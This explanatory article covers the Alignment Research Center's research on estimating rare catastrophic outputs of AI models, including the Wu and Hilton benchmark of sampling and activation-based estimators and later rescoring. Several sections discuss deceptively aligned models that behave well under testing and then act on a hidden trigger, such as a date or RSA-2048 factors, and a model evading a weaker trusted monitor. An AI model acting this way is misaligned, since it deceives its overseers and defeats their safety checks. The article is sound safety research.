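# Estimating the Probability of Rare Catastrophic AI Outputs: The Alignment Research Center's Program

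## The problem: failures too rare to find by testing

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a machine learning model's output has some property, when that property is too rare to measure by running the model on random inputs and counting. The property of interest is usually that the output is catastrophic. An AI system that gives good answers on every test might still, on one input in a hundred million, propose something that would kill many people. Since 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has treated estimating such probabilities as a research problem in its own right.

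Paul Christiano, who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. He is now its executive director and describes it as a nonprofit developing "white-box" analysis of neural networks, which examines a network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Jacob Hilton. ARC Evals, a group that evaluates AI models, is now the separate organization METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, and played no part in this research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Christiano would join its board (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026).

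The exact form of the problem comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a paper that Gabriel Wu began as a visitor to ARC. A model M takes an input x and returns an output M(x). The input distribution D is a precisely specified source of random inputs. C is a program that returns 1 if an output has the property in question, the target behavior, and 0 if it does not. The task is to estimate

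Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when that probability is too small for naive sampling, which means running M on random inputs and counting the 1s. Once someone has fixed D, M and C, the answer is a definite number, as definite as the number of primes below a million. The difficulty is all in getting at it cheaply.

Counting failures gives a poor estimate of a very small probability unless the number of runs is very large. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10 million and a tester can run the model 65,536 times, roughly the number Wu and Hilton allowed the methods they tested. The chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^65,536, or about 0.7%. The tester would almost always count zero, just as they would if the true probability were 1 in a trillion. By the usual statistical rule, n runs without a failure exclude (at 95% confidence) only probabilities above about 3/n, which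 here is 1 in 22,000. A tester who did see one failure would estimate a probability of 1 in 65,536, which is about 150 times too high. Getting within about 10% of the true probability takes around a hundred failures, which would require about a billion runs.

### The engineering assistant

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains why the problem matters for safety. Xu imagines a powerful AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. Its users want help with all sorts of projects, but they want it never to suggest something like building a doomsday device. Xu uses "catastrophic" only for behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but not catastrophic in this sense.

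A catastrophe detector, a program that runs alongside the assistant, labels each suggested action catastrophic or not. Xu assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching any real catastrophe, and that a useful assistant could exist that never sets it off. Xu also assumes that developers can practically use the detector in training, but not to filter every output afterwards. Filtering could also cause harm in an emergency if blocking the assistant's advice left no safe alternative.

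The most common remedy today is adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and developers then train the model until it behaves well on those inputs. Ordinary users may later stumble on inputs the red team never considered. Hostile users may search with more resources than the red team had, and Xu points out that people often "jailbreak" AI systems (get them to ignore their safety training) shortly after release. More worryingly, an intelligent system might avoid acting badly precisely when it suspects it is in training.

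Xu calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign and pretends to be benign. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet. It does exactly what its developers want if the answer is no, and something completely different if the answer is yes. A red team could change the dates on newspaper articles it feeds the model, but a capable model would probably spot the inconsistencies and conclude that it was being tested.

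Xu proposes asking the red team for a distribution D over inputs, which is easier to supply than a specific catastrophic input, and then estimating the probability that an input drawn from D is catastrophic. A deceptive model that is extremely good at recognizing tests will still occasionally mistake one for real use, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. No red team would ever see this mistake, but it would make the model's probability of catastrophe far higher than an honest model's, because a catastrophic action is too intricate for an honest model to take by accident. A rough estimate would therefore be enough to reveal that the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

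All of this depends on the detector, and Xu admits that ARC does not know how to build one with the properties it needs. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger model's suggestions. To compensate for being weaker, the trusted system would have more time to think, could question the stronger model and run its own experiments, and could flag anything it does not understand. The plan can work even if the detector catches catastrophes only rarely. But it fails if there is a class of catastrophic actions that the weaker system has no chance of recognizing and the stronger model knows which they are, because a deceptive model could then take only those actions and look benign. And if honest models set off false alarms more often than deceptive models slip up, the estimate cannot be used to distinguish them. ARC hopes eventually to distinguish an action that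 looks benign because it is benign from one that the model selected to look benign. ARC has not made the detector a priority because Xu thinks ARC is more likely to fail at estimation than at specifying catastrophe, though a reader could reasonably judge the opposite.

### From rare in training to likely in use

A failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million matters partly because people use models so often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues observe that with billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviors will occur. At a billion queries a day, a 1-in-10-million failure happens about a hundred times daily. If even one occurrence is unacceptable, training on far fewer inputs than the model receives in use cannot make the probability low enough.

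The other answer is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and in use. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from October 2024, notes that an event which almost never happens in training may become likely in deployment, either because an adversary chooses the inputs or because the model learned a goal that matched the intended one only on the training data. In the extreme case, deceptive alignment, the 2032 model's rate of catastrophe is negligible for years and then rises to nearly one.

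Distribution shift also makes it hard to choose D. If no training input could pass for one from 2032, even an accurate estimate on training inputs would not measure the risk in 2032. ARC therefore wants a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, even a minute one. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that the red team cannot guess, such as the name of the president in 2032. Nearly all of the resulting newspapers will look false to the model, but the distribution should include one that looks real. Suppose the model has three neurons that each check one such detail, and it misbehaves if all three fire together. An estimation method that identifies this structure in the network could detect the danger even though nobody has an input that fires all three.

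Easier ways to widen a distribution include adding noise to training inputs or having other AI systems rewrite them. At the extreme, a uniform distribution over all inputs contains every catastrophic input. Xu concedes that these may be highly unrealistic and make up a small fraction of the inputs a deployed system would receive.

A wide input distribution can give very little probability to the inputs that trigger bad behavior, a problem that a former ARC researcher now at the European AI Office raises in a post also titled *Low Probability Estimation*. The post uses an old example of Christiano's, a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from a public factoring challenge. The model can check the factors instantly, but nobody building a test distribution can write them down. Any distribution made in advance gives the right factors an astronomically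 low probability, so even a perfect estimator would return an astronomically low risk, and training the model to lower that figure (ARC's ultimate aim for its estimates) would achieve nothing. Xu had already granted that wide distributions will miss some deceptive models. The hope for such cases is to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate includes any information the system has about its future inputs. The former researcher knows of no proposal for how to do this.

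### Estimating without a bad input

ARC's confidence that someone could estimate an event's probability without ever seeing the event comes from earlier work. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is about what ARC calls heuristic arguments, which are deductive estimates that fall short of proof and remain open to revision. They rely mainly on the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of A and B but not how the two are related, we provisionally take the probability of both to be P(A) × P(B).

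Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime, so the presumption of independence gives a chance of roughly 1 in 85 that x and x + 2 are both prime. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30%. The presumption also gives 1 in 85 for x and x + 1, but the true chance is zero for any x above 2, because one of two neighboring numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this weakness: a heuristic estimate reflects only the structure someone has noticed so far, and a single further observation can overturn it.

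Such an estimate is useful for rare catastrophes because it requires no example of one. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that yields one particular output is computationally infeasible, but treating each output bit as an independent fair coin gives the probability of that output, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then corrects for the change, doesn't help here because it still requires finding an input that yields the output. ARC's early alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to a model's internal values and uses its tail to estimate the probability. Xu sketches an example closer to the intended use. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 directions at once, and for each direction the model has a feature, active on 1 input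 in 100, that would make the action too large in that direction. If we presume the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

That figure could be far too low. If one hidden cause switches on all 20 features together, the true probability might be nearer 1 in 100. A commenter under Xu's essay raised this objection using the RSA-2048 model. Such a model might run many checks that the factoring is genuine, and an estimator that missed their common cause would understate the risk by a factor exponential in the number of checks. An estimator could also overstate the risk if it failed to distinguish a model that would invent fake bioweapon instructions for a novel from one that would give real instructions. The commenter thought a purely algorithmic method was unlikely to capture all this. Xu agreed that it was "overall not that likely that everything pans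 out as hoped", and added that ARC was open to learning some of the structure from experiments.

Accurate estimation is also NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case almost certainly does not exist. Xu replies that ARC does not need one. Consider a model that misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula made of many clauses, each with three distinct variables. A random input satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, so for k clauses the presumption of independence gives (7/8)ᵏ, which is exactly right on average if the formula was picked at random. If training instead selected the formula for being easy to satisfy, the estimate is badly off. But in that case training used a feasible amount of computation to find the information it needed to select the formula, and an estimator might recover that information with a similar amount. The estimator therefore has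 to account only for the information training had, which is much less than the whole truth. It is unclear what this means in practice. The former ARC researcher reports having tried hard to understand it for a year at ARC and still being unable to explain it.

### Objections about detectors, monitors and long reasoning

Another commenter asked Xu whether the detector is a single large neural network. If so, the commenter didn't see how it could take extra time to think, question the stronger model or run experiments, as the plan requires. If it is more elaborate, solving the estimation problem for one network may leave most of the work undone. Xu answered that real detectors would probably combine neural networks with other things, such as scientific literature and Python. A network reasoning at length could take extra time and question the stronger model, though it couldn't run experiments.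 Xu thought a method that handled the worst case for one network should extend to such combinations fairly easily.

The commenter also suggested that if the detector can be reduced to one quick pass through a weak model, developers could run it on everything the strong model produces. This approach, called trusted monitoring, would solve most of the same problem. Xu replied that monitoring catches catastrophes as they arise, whereas ARC wants a model that is unlikely to produce them at all, which matters where no safe fallback exists. The commenter accepted this. Xu's distinction narrows the case for estimation, because in the many settings where a system can stop and wait for a check, developers can already use a monitor but don't yet have a good estimator.

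Both approaches need a detector that the model cannot fool. Xu conceded this but held that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. A detector that weak would be easier to build, but it would make estimation harder because the event to estimate would be rarer. If a deceptive model misbehaves on one in a million inputs and the detector catches one in a million of those cases, the event to estimate has a probability of 10⁻¹².

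The commenter's last worry was that a single forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, is too easy a case. A model that reasons in writing makes thousands of passes, picking a token (a word or piece of a word) after each one and feeding it back in. Each pick is an abrupt choice that is hard to approximate smoothly. Showing that a long deliberation always ends in "no catastrophe", despite warning signs along the way, looks much harder than showing that certain internal values stay within bounds. Xu acknowledged the gap but guessed that it was "probably not that bad", because an estimator for a single pass must already work with the abstract concepts inside the network, and long reasoning would require something similar.

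An audience member made much the same point to Hilton in 2025, saying that realistic disasters involve long interactions rather than one bad prompt. Hilton agreed that a usable method would have to cover repeated sampling, and even a model that calls Python and reads back the result, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious". Hilton said this is one reason ARC works largely on theory, looking for methods that could handle any formal system, whether a neural network or a Python interpreter.

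## Four ways to compute an estimate

Wu and Hilton started with a much simpler case than a model that reasons at length and calls Python. Their models are small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one to four layers. A transformer turns its input tokens into lists of numbers (activations), transforms these layer by layer, and multiplies the final list by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the output. The stand-in for a catastrophe is that the output is one chosen token t, such as "tree" in Hilton's example. If M_t(x) is the logit of token t on input x, the task is to estimate

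Pr[M_t(x) > M_i(x) for every other token i].

Each input distribution draws every token independently of the others. One, for example, fills the blanks in "A for _ R for _ C for _" with random words that start with the right letter. Most of the resulting text is nonsense, but independence makes the probability of a whole input easy to compute as the product p(x) = p₁(x₁) × … × p_k(x_k), where k is the number of tokens.

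The Alignment Research Center concedes that preventing a single forbidden word doesn't require an estimator, because a filter could block it. But the formal definition covers much more than single words. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can be defined precisely as GPT-4 answering yes when shown the output and asked whether it contains bugs.

Wu and Hilton devised four methods for this case and let each use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. Two search for inputs that trigger the target behavior, and the other two fit a distribution to the numbers the model computes just before its output.

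### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a substitute distribution q that triggers the event often, then corrects for the switch. Write 1[M(x) = t] for a quantity that is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

Pr[M(x) = t] = Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t].

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from q. A tester can therefore sample inputs from q, score each triggering input p(x)/q(x) and every other input 0, and take the mean of the scores.

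Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁷ and 10% of samples from q trigger the event. Suppose also that each triggering input is about a million times more likely under q than under p, so each hit has a weight near 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples give about 100 hits, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷, typically within about 10% of the true value. Naive sampling would need around a billion runs to be as accurate.

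The ideal q would draw only triggering inputs, in the same proportions as the original distribution does. Every weight would then equal the unknown probability, and a single sample would be enough, but computing the weights would require already knowing that probability. A practical q has to make the rare inputs common and still represent all of them fairly. Hilton contrasts this with adversarial training, which focuses on the inputs a particular adversary can find.

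Poor coverage is hard to notice. Suppose the triggering inputs in the example belong to one family, and a second family has a total probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷ but q reaches it only once in a million draws. The true probability is now 10⁻⁶. If testers repeat the whole procedure many times, 999 repetitions in 1,000 will miss the second family and give about 10⁻⁷, ten times too low. In the remaining one, a single input with a weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, 900 times too high. The estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, but a tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly miss most of the risk. If q can never reach the second family, the average is also too low.

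### ITGIS: scoring each token separately

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds q by making helpful tokens more common. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis, gives the full procedure. For each position i and each possible token w, ITGIS computes a score s_i(w) from the gradient of the target logit. The gradient approximates how much the logit would change if w stood at position i, and the score is the average of this over many inputs. The new distribution at that position is

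q_i(w) ∝ p_i(w) · exp(s_i(w)/T).

The constant T, the temperature, controls how far q departs from p. At T = 1, if one token scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. A low temperature concentrates q on a few high-scoring tokens and risks missing whole families of triggering inputs, while a high temperature keeps q close to p, so sampling produces few hits.

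The definition is circular, because the scores are averages over inputs from q and q depends on the scores. ITGIS therefore works in rounds. It starts with every score at zero, so that q = p. In each round it draws a batch of inputs from the current q, computes their gradients and updates the scores. The scores are a running average in which a batch's weight is multiplied by 0.9 with each later round. Each batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, and the final answer is the mean of these estimates.

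ITGIS cannot represent interactions between tokens. Suppose the target logit is high only when the last two tokens match. Each token's effect then depends on its neighbor. If all tokens are equally common and the model treats them alike, they all get the same average score, and q is no better than the original distribution.

### MHIS: a random walk over whole inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the entire input by its target logit:

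q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z.

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. q now assigns the right amount of extra probability to inputs whose last two tokens match. However, it no longer splits into a separate distribution for each position, which rules out sampling from it directly.

MHIS instead takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, computes the gradient of the target logit there, and draws a replacement token that favors a higher logit. This step adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts. If x′ is the modified input and φ(x′|x) is the chance of proposing it from x, the walk moves to x′ with probability

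min(1, q(x′)φ(x|x′) / q(x)φ(x′|x)),

and otherwise stays at x. Z cancels in this ratio, so the walk can proceed without it. In the long run the walk visits each input as often as q would draw it. MHIS discards an initial stretch, the burn-in, to let the walk get away from its random starting point.

The weight of a triggering input is p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T), so an input that q makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth as much. The walk's samples can be used to estimate Z, because the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over q is 1/Z. Wu reports that the way of estimating Z matters little and that most of the error comes from elsewhere. The last line of the pseudocode in the thesis inverts the weight, giving exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z. This is probably a misprint, since the formula in the text is correct.

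MHIS fails when the walk is too short to reach all the important families of triggering inputs. Each step changes one token, so the walk may never get from one family to another if that requires changing several tokens at once. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues ran into something similar in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* when they tested GPT-2, a larger model than Wu and Hilton's. Their variant of MHIS uses a quick gradient test to screen out poor replacements before running the model on them, which cut running time by 16.4% on a one-layer model at similar accuracy. On GPT-2, both the variant and the original gave estimates far from the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, with 65,536 model calls, the walk rarely entered the region where the event occurs.

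The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo and Adaptive Multi-Level Splitting, might have outperformed both ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton were more interested in methods that don't have to find a triggering input, so they did not try these samplers.

### Modeling the activations

Xu's essay for the Alignment Research Center sketches how such a method might work. The method treats the model and the catastrophe detector as one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. It uses a family of simple distributions to describe the activations at each layer. Starting from the input distribution, it works out how each layer changes the distribution, then replaces the result with the closest member of the family before moving to the next layer. The estimate is the probability that the last distribution gives to 1.

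The simplest family is the multidimensional Gaussian, or bell curve. Passing a Gaussian through a layer usually produces a distribution that isn't Gaussian, but the closest Gaussian to it, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, has the same means and covariances. Xu also considers describing each layer as a sum of independent features, each active to a random degree. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding meaningful features in a network, but it derives each layer's features from those of the previous layer instead of from sampled data. In principle, it could therefore find features that no sample shows. However, the divergence is an average, so it favors features that explain typical behavior. A "lethality" feature that is vital for predicting catastrophe could be nearly useless for describing ordinary inputs. Xu leaves open what measure should replace the divergence.

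Xu considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed its values. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes the result on along with x, and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a simple distribution cannot express how h(x) depends on x, so the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. To fix this, the method would have to detect that both layers do the same computation, which requires modeling the whole network at once.

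A model of the whole network has a problem whichever combinations of activations it allows. If it includes combinations that no input could produce, it can wrongly predict that the network's internal consistency checks will fail. If it includes only combinations that some input produces, it amounts to a distribution over inputs, and can give a positive estimate only when a triggering input exists. Suppose a function on N inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of the chance of a 1 on a random input is 1/(2N), but no distribution over inputs can reliably give that estimate. Xu suggests working with summary properties of the activations, such as their averages and covariances, without requiring that any real distribution has them.

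Wu and Hilton tried passing Gaussians through their models. According to Wu, this worked poorly because the real activations were far from Gaussian, especially when the input distribution had few possible values. The two methods they kept avoid propagating a distribution by running the model on random inputs and fitting one only at the end.

### QLD: recombining two halves of the activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) grew out of a failed attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. Hilton recounts that the bulk of the distribution did not predict its tails, and that the useful part of the attempt was the idea of splitting the logits into two parts.

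QLD runs the model on n random inputs and records the final activations v, just before the matrix that turns them into logits. It then whitens them, shifting and rescaling them to have mean zero, equal spread in every direction and no correlation between perpendicular directions. It chooses a direction d and splits each whitened vector into a part a along d and a perpendicular remainder b. If a and b are independent, any a can go with any b, so n real samples yield n² synthetic ones. Hilton compares this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle and inferring that a blue triangle and a red circle could also exist. The estimate is the fraction of synthetic vectors for which t has the highest logit.

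With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but QLD does not need to check each one. The condition that t scores higher than every other token is a set of linear inequalities. For any fixed b, the values of a that satisfy all of them form a single interval, so QLD can sort the a's and quickly count how many fall inside it. Running the model n times takes nearly all the compute.

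QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target behavior needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs on one input in a thousand. QLD would estimate the behavior's probability as one in a million. Even though a and b are uncorrelated, the true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two unusual values never occur together, to one in a thousand, if they always do. QLD also assumes that a and b contribute about equally to the target behavior, and its estimate is noisy if they don't.

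QLD can need far fewer runs than naive sampling. For example, a Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by five standard deviations with probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so naive sampling needs about 3.5 million runs to expect one hit. Suppose an event with this probability happens when a and b each fall in their own range. If the two are equally rare, about 1,900 runs should produce one of each, and QLD can combine them. If a is in range once in 4,300 runs and b once in 810, QLD needs about 4,300 runs, enough to expect the rarer one. If the event depends only on a, splitting doesn't help, and QLD also needs about 3.5 million. These figures ignore constant factors and assume separate ranges. If a and b instead add up to cross a shared threshold, even an equal split takes roughly 20,000 runs to match the accuracy of 3.5 million naive ones.

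After trying several directions, Wu and Hilton chose for d the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely way for the model to output t. The choice does not guarantee that a and b contribute equally to the outcome. If t had only one competing token, the shortest vector would be perpendicular to the boundary between them, a alone would determine the output, and QLD would be no better than naive sampling. With a whole vocabulary of competing tokens, b can also affect the output. Wu notes that splitting the activations into k parts would give nᵏ synthetic samples but rule out the sorting shortcut. Modeling one of the parts as Gaussian, which allows a positive estimate even when no synthetic sample produces t, did worse than plain QLD.

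One listener asked Hilton how QLD looks inside the model if it uses only the logits. Hilton replied that QLD works on the final hidden layer, one linear step before the logits. He agreed that the distinction between methods that look inside the model and those that don't is somewhat arbitrary, since the importance sampling methods use gradients. ARC hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

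### GLD: a bell curve for the gap

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It records how far the target logit falls below the highest logit on each random input, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and calculates the probability under that Gaussian of a gap of zero or less. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations below the mean, so the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. In practice, Wu uses a slightly different formula with four adjustable constants, chosen to give the best results across all the target tokens for a given input distribution.

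Small errors in the fit greatly change the estimate this far into the tail. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, the probability is nearly ten times higher. A worse problem is that the typical gaps may not be informative about the rare cases. The model might output "tree" only when an unusual phrase switches on a separate mechanism. The gaps on thousands of ordinary inputs could then fit a bell curve perfectly without revealing that mechanism.

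### When no triggering input can be found

The case for extrapolating despite these weaknesses is clearest for SHA-256, the Alignment Research Center's example of a scrambling function. ITGIS and MHIS rely on some inputs coming closer to the target than others. Changing one character of a SHA-256 input scrambles the whole output, so neither method can work its way toward the target, and both would return zero.

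QLD's 4.3 billion combinations would not reach a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ either, but splitting into more parts can. A tester can treat each of the 256 output bits as a separate part and use 65,536 random inputs to measure how often each bit takes its desired value. Each does so about half the time, and the measured frequency has a typical relative error of 1/256. Multiplying the 256 frequencies gives 2⁻²⁵⁶ to within about 6%, without any example of the event.

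The calculation depends on the presumption that the bits are independent. Suppose someone altered the function to return the chosen output whenever the input begins with a secret 64-bit password. On uniformly random inputs, the true probability of that output would rise from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to about 2⁻⁶⁴, but 65,536 samples would almost certainly give the same bit frequencies as before. An estimator would have to examine the altered program to detect the change.

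## How well the estimates matched the truth

Wu and Hilton compared the four methods on three small transformer language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code, and English and Spanish words. They needed events too rare for the methods to sample but common enough to measure by brute force. For each model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often it output each token, which gave them the ground truth. They then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method computation equivalent to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs to estimate them. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only once the methods were final, to avoid tuning the methods to the test.

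### Scoring an estimate

Ordinary squared error would not work as a score, because an estimate of zero for every token would be off by at most 10⁻⁵ and look excellent. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate e:

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. If the estimate is ten times too low, p/e is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. If it is ten times too high, the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The gap widens as the error grows, so the loss is 94 for a hundredfold underestimate and 3.6 for a hundredfold overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

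The loss also rewards honest reporting of uncertainty. Suppose that, given the available evidence, p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the right probability to act on. Under squared error on a logarithmic scale, a common alternative, the best estimate would be 10⁻⁷, fifty times lower.

### The 2025 result

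The paper, which the Alignment Research Center called its first empirical one, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. These are the average losses on the 4-layer model:

| Method | Average loss, 4 layers |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.48 |
| QLD | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.48 |

The constant guess gives every token in a distribution the same probability and ignores the model. GLD, the bell curve fitted to the logit gap, barely improves on it. QLD, which recombines two halves of the activations, has a loss about a sixth lower than the constant guess, and MHIS, the random walk over inputs, has a loss over two fifths lower. MHIS is still far from precise, since its loss of 1.48 is what an estimate 3.8 times too low, or 11 times too high, would have.

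The ranking has exceptions. On Spanish text, QLD beat MHIS on the 4-layer model. ITGIS, which scores each token position separately, did better than MHIS on the smaller models. Wu and Hilton suspect that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS cannot represent.

More computation would not make QLD accurate. Part of its error is chance variation in the sampled activations, which shrinks as the sample grows. The rest comes from assuming that the two halves are independent, and more samples don't correct that. With unlimited samples, QLD would converge on the probability the event would have if the halves really were independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran QLD five times on each of 264 targets. Repeated estimates for the same token typically varied by 10% or less, while the error varied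 from token to token by factors of roughly 4 to 60, so nearly all the error comes from the assumption. MHIS's error would shrink toward zero with enough computation, because a long enough walk would eventually reach every family of triggering inputs.

The former ARC researcher who raised the RSA-2048 problem considers the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, but adds that these first experiments don't settle the question. That seems like the right reading of the table. QLD is a crude version of what ARC wants, since it uses only the last layer and one blanket assumption of independence. Its poor performance is therefore weak evidence against better methods, though the paper offers no evidence that such methods exist.

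Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation methods for reasons the benchmark could not test. Importance sampling is a form of red-teaming and fails wherever red-teaming fails, whereas QLD does not correspond to any way of searching for bad inputs. The benchmark favored searching because these models had not been trained to hide the behavior and the gradient of the target logit usually pointed toward inputs that produced it.

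### A fit that needs the answers

Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's outputs before computing the losses in the table, because ITGIS and MHIS often find no triggering input and return zero, which has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. They passed each output x through a function a·xᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss on all tokens except the one being scored.

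This adjustment can hide large errors. If a method's estimates are all 50 times too high, setting a to 1/50 makes them perfect. If a method returns zero for half the tokens, b replaces each zero with a plausible small number. The adjusted score therefore measures whether a method's outputs contain information about the true probabilities, which is a reasonable test for a research prototype, but not whether the unadjusted estimates can be trusted.

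Choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities of many similar events, which a developer worried about a rare catastrophe does not have. The developer could fit a, b and c on more common events, which naive sampling can measure, and hope that the fit carries over to rarer ones, but the 2025 scores do not show whether it would.

### Rescoring without the fit

Parulekar and Liu ran the same methods on the same models and distributions but scored the raw outputs. To keep the penalty for a zero finite, they replaced the Itakura–Saito loss with a more general one. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

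p^(α−2) · ∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt,

with t running between p and e. The small constant ε caps the cost of a zero. The constant α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 2 and ε = 0 this is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 it is nearly symmetric, so a tenfold error costs about 3 in either direction.

They also added a method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly likely steps:

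1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors recorded on random inputs, and score each by how far the target logit is above or below its highest rival.
2. Keep the top 40% and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy in a random walk that favors typical activations and never falls below the cutoff.
4. Repeat with a higher cutoff until the target logit wins, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

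At 40% per round, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 rounds. To define what is "typical" for the walk, GA-AMLS fits a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian and treats the whitened coordinates as independent. It therefore also relies on a presumption of independence, and the walk may reach activations that no text could produce. The shape of the tails can greatly affect accuracy. In a small test on hexadecimal text, 11 of 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a Gaussian, compared with 1 of 12 with the heavier-tailed distribution.

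These are the average losses over the eight distributions (lower is better):

| Penalty | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly symmetric (α = 1.5) | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Harsh on underestimates (α = 2) | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

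QLD now beats both importance sampling methods on average at every model size, under both penalties. Under the nearly symmetric penalty, it beats both in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. ITGIS does better in the other two, which are the "A for _ R for _ C for _" prompts at 1 and 2 layers.

This qualifies the 2025 result but doesn't simply overturn it. The very large losses of MHIS and ITGIS come largely from estimates of zero, and ε determines how much loss each zero adds. With the values of ε in the table, an estimate of zero for an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁷ gives a loss of about 330 at α = 1.5 and about 300,000 at α = 2. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that the importance sampling losses fall steeply as ε grows, enough to change those methods' ranking against the others at the largest values. They also corrected a bug in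 the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. It is therefore unclear how much of the reversal comes from dropping the fit and how much from the new loss and the corrected code.

The two results are compatible. After a correction based on known probabilities, the importance sampling outputs are a better guide to which events are rarer, but without that correction QLD gives the more usable number. A tester would at least know that a zero from MHIS means only that the search found nothing, but couldn't tell from a QLD estimate how wrong it is.

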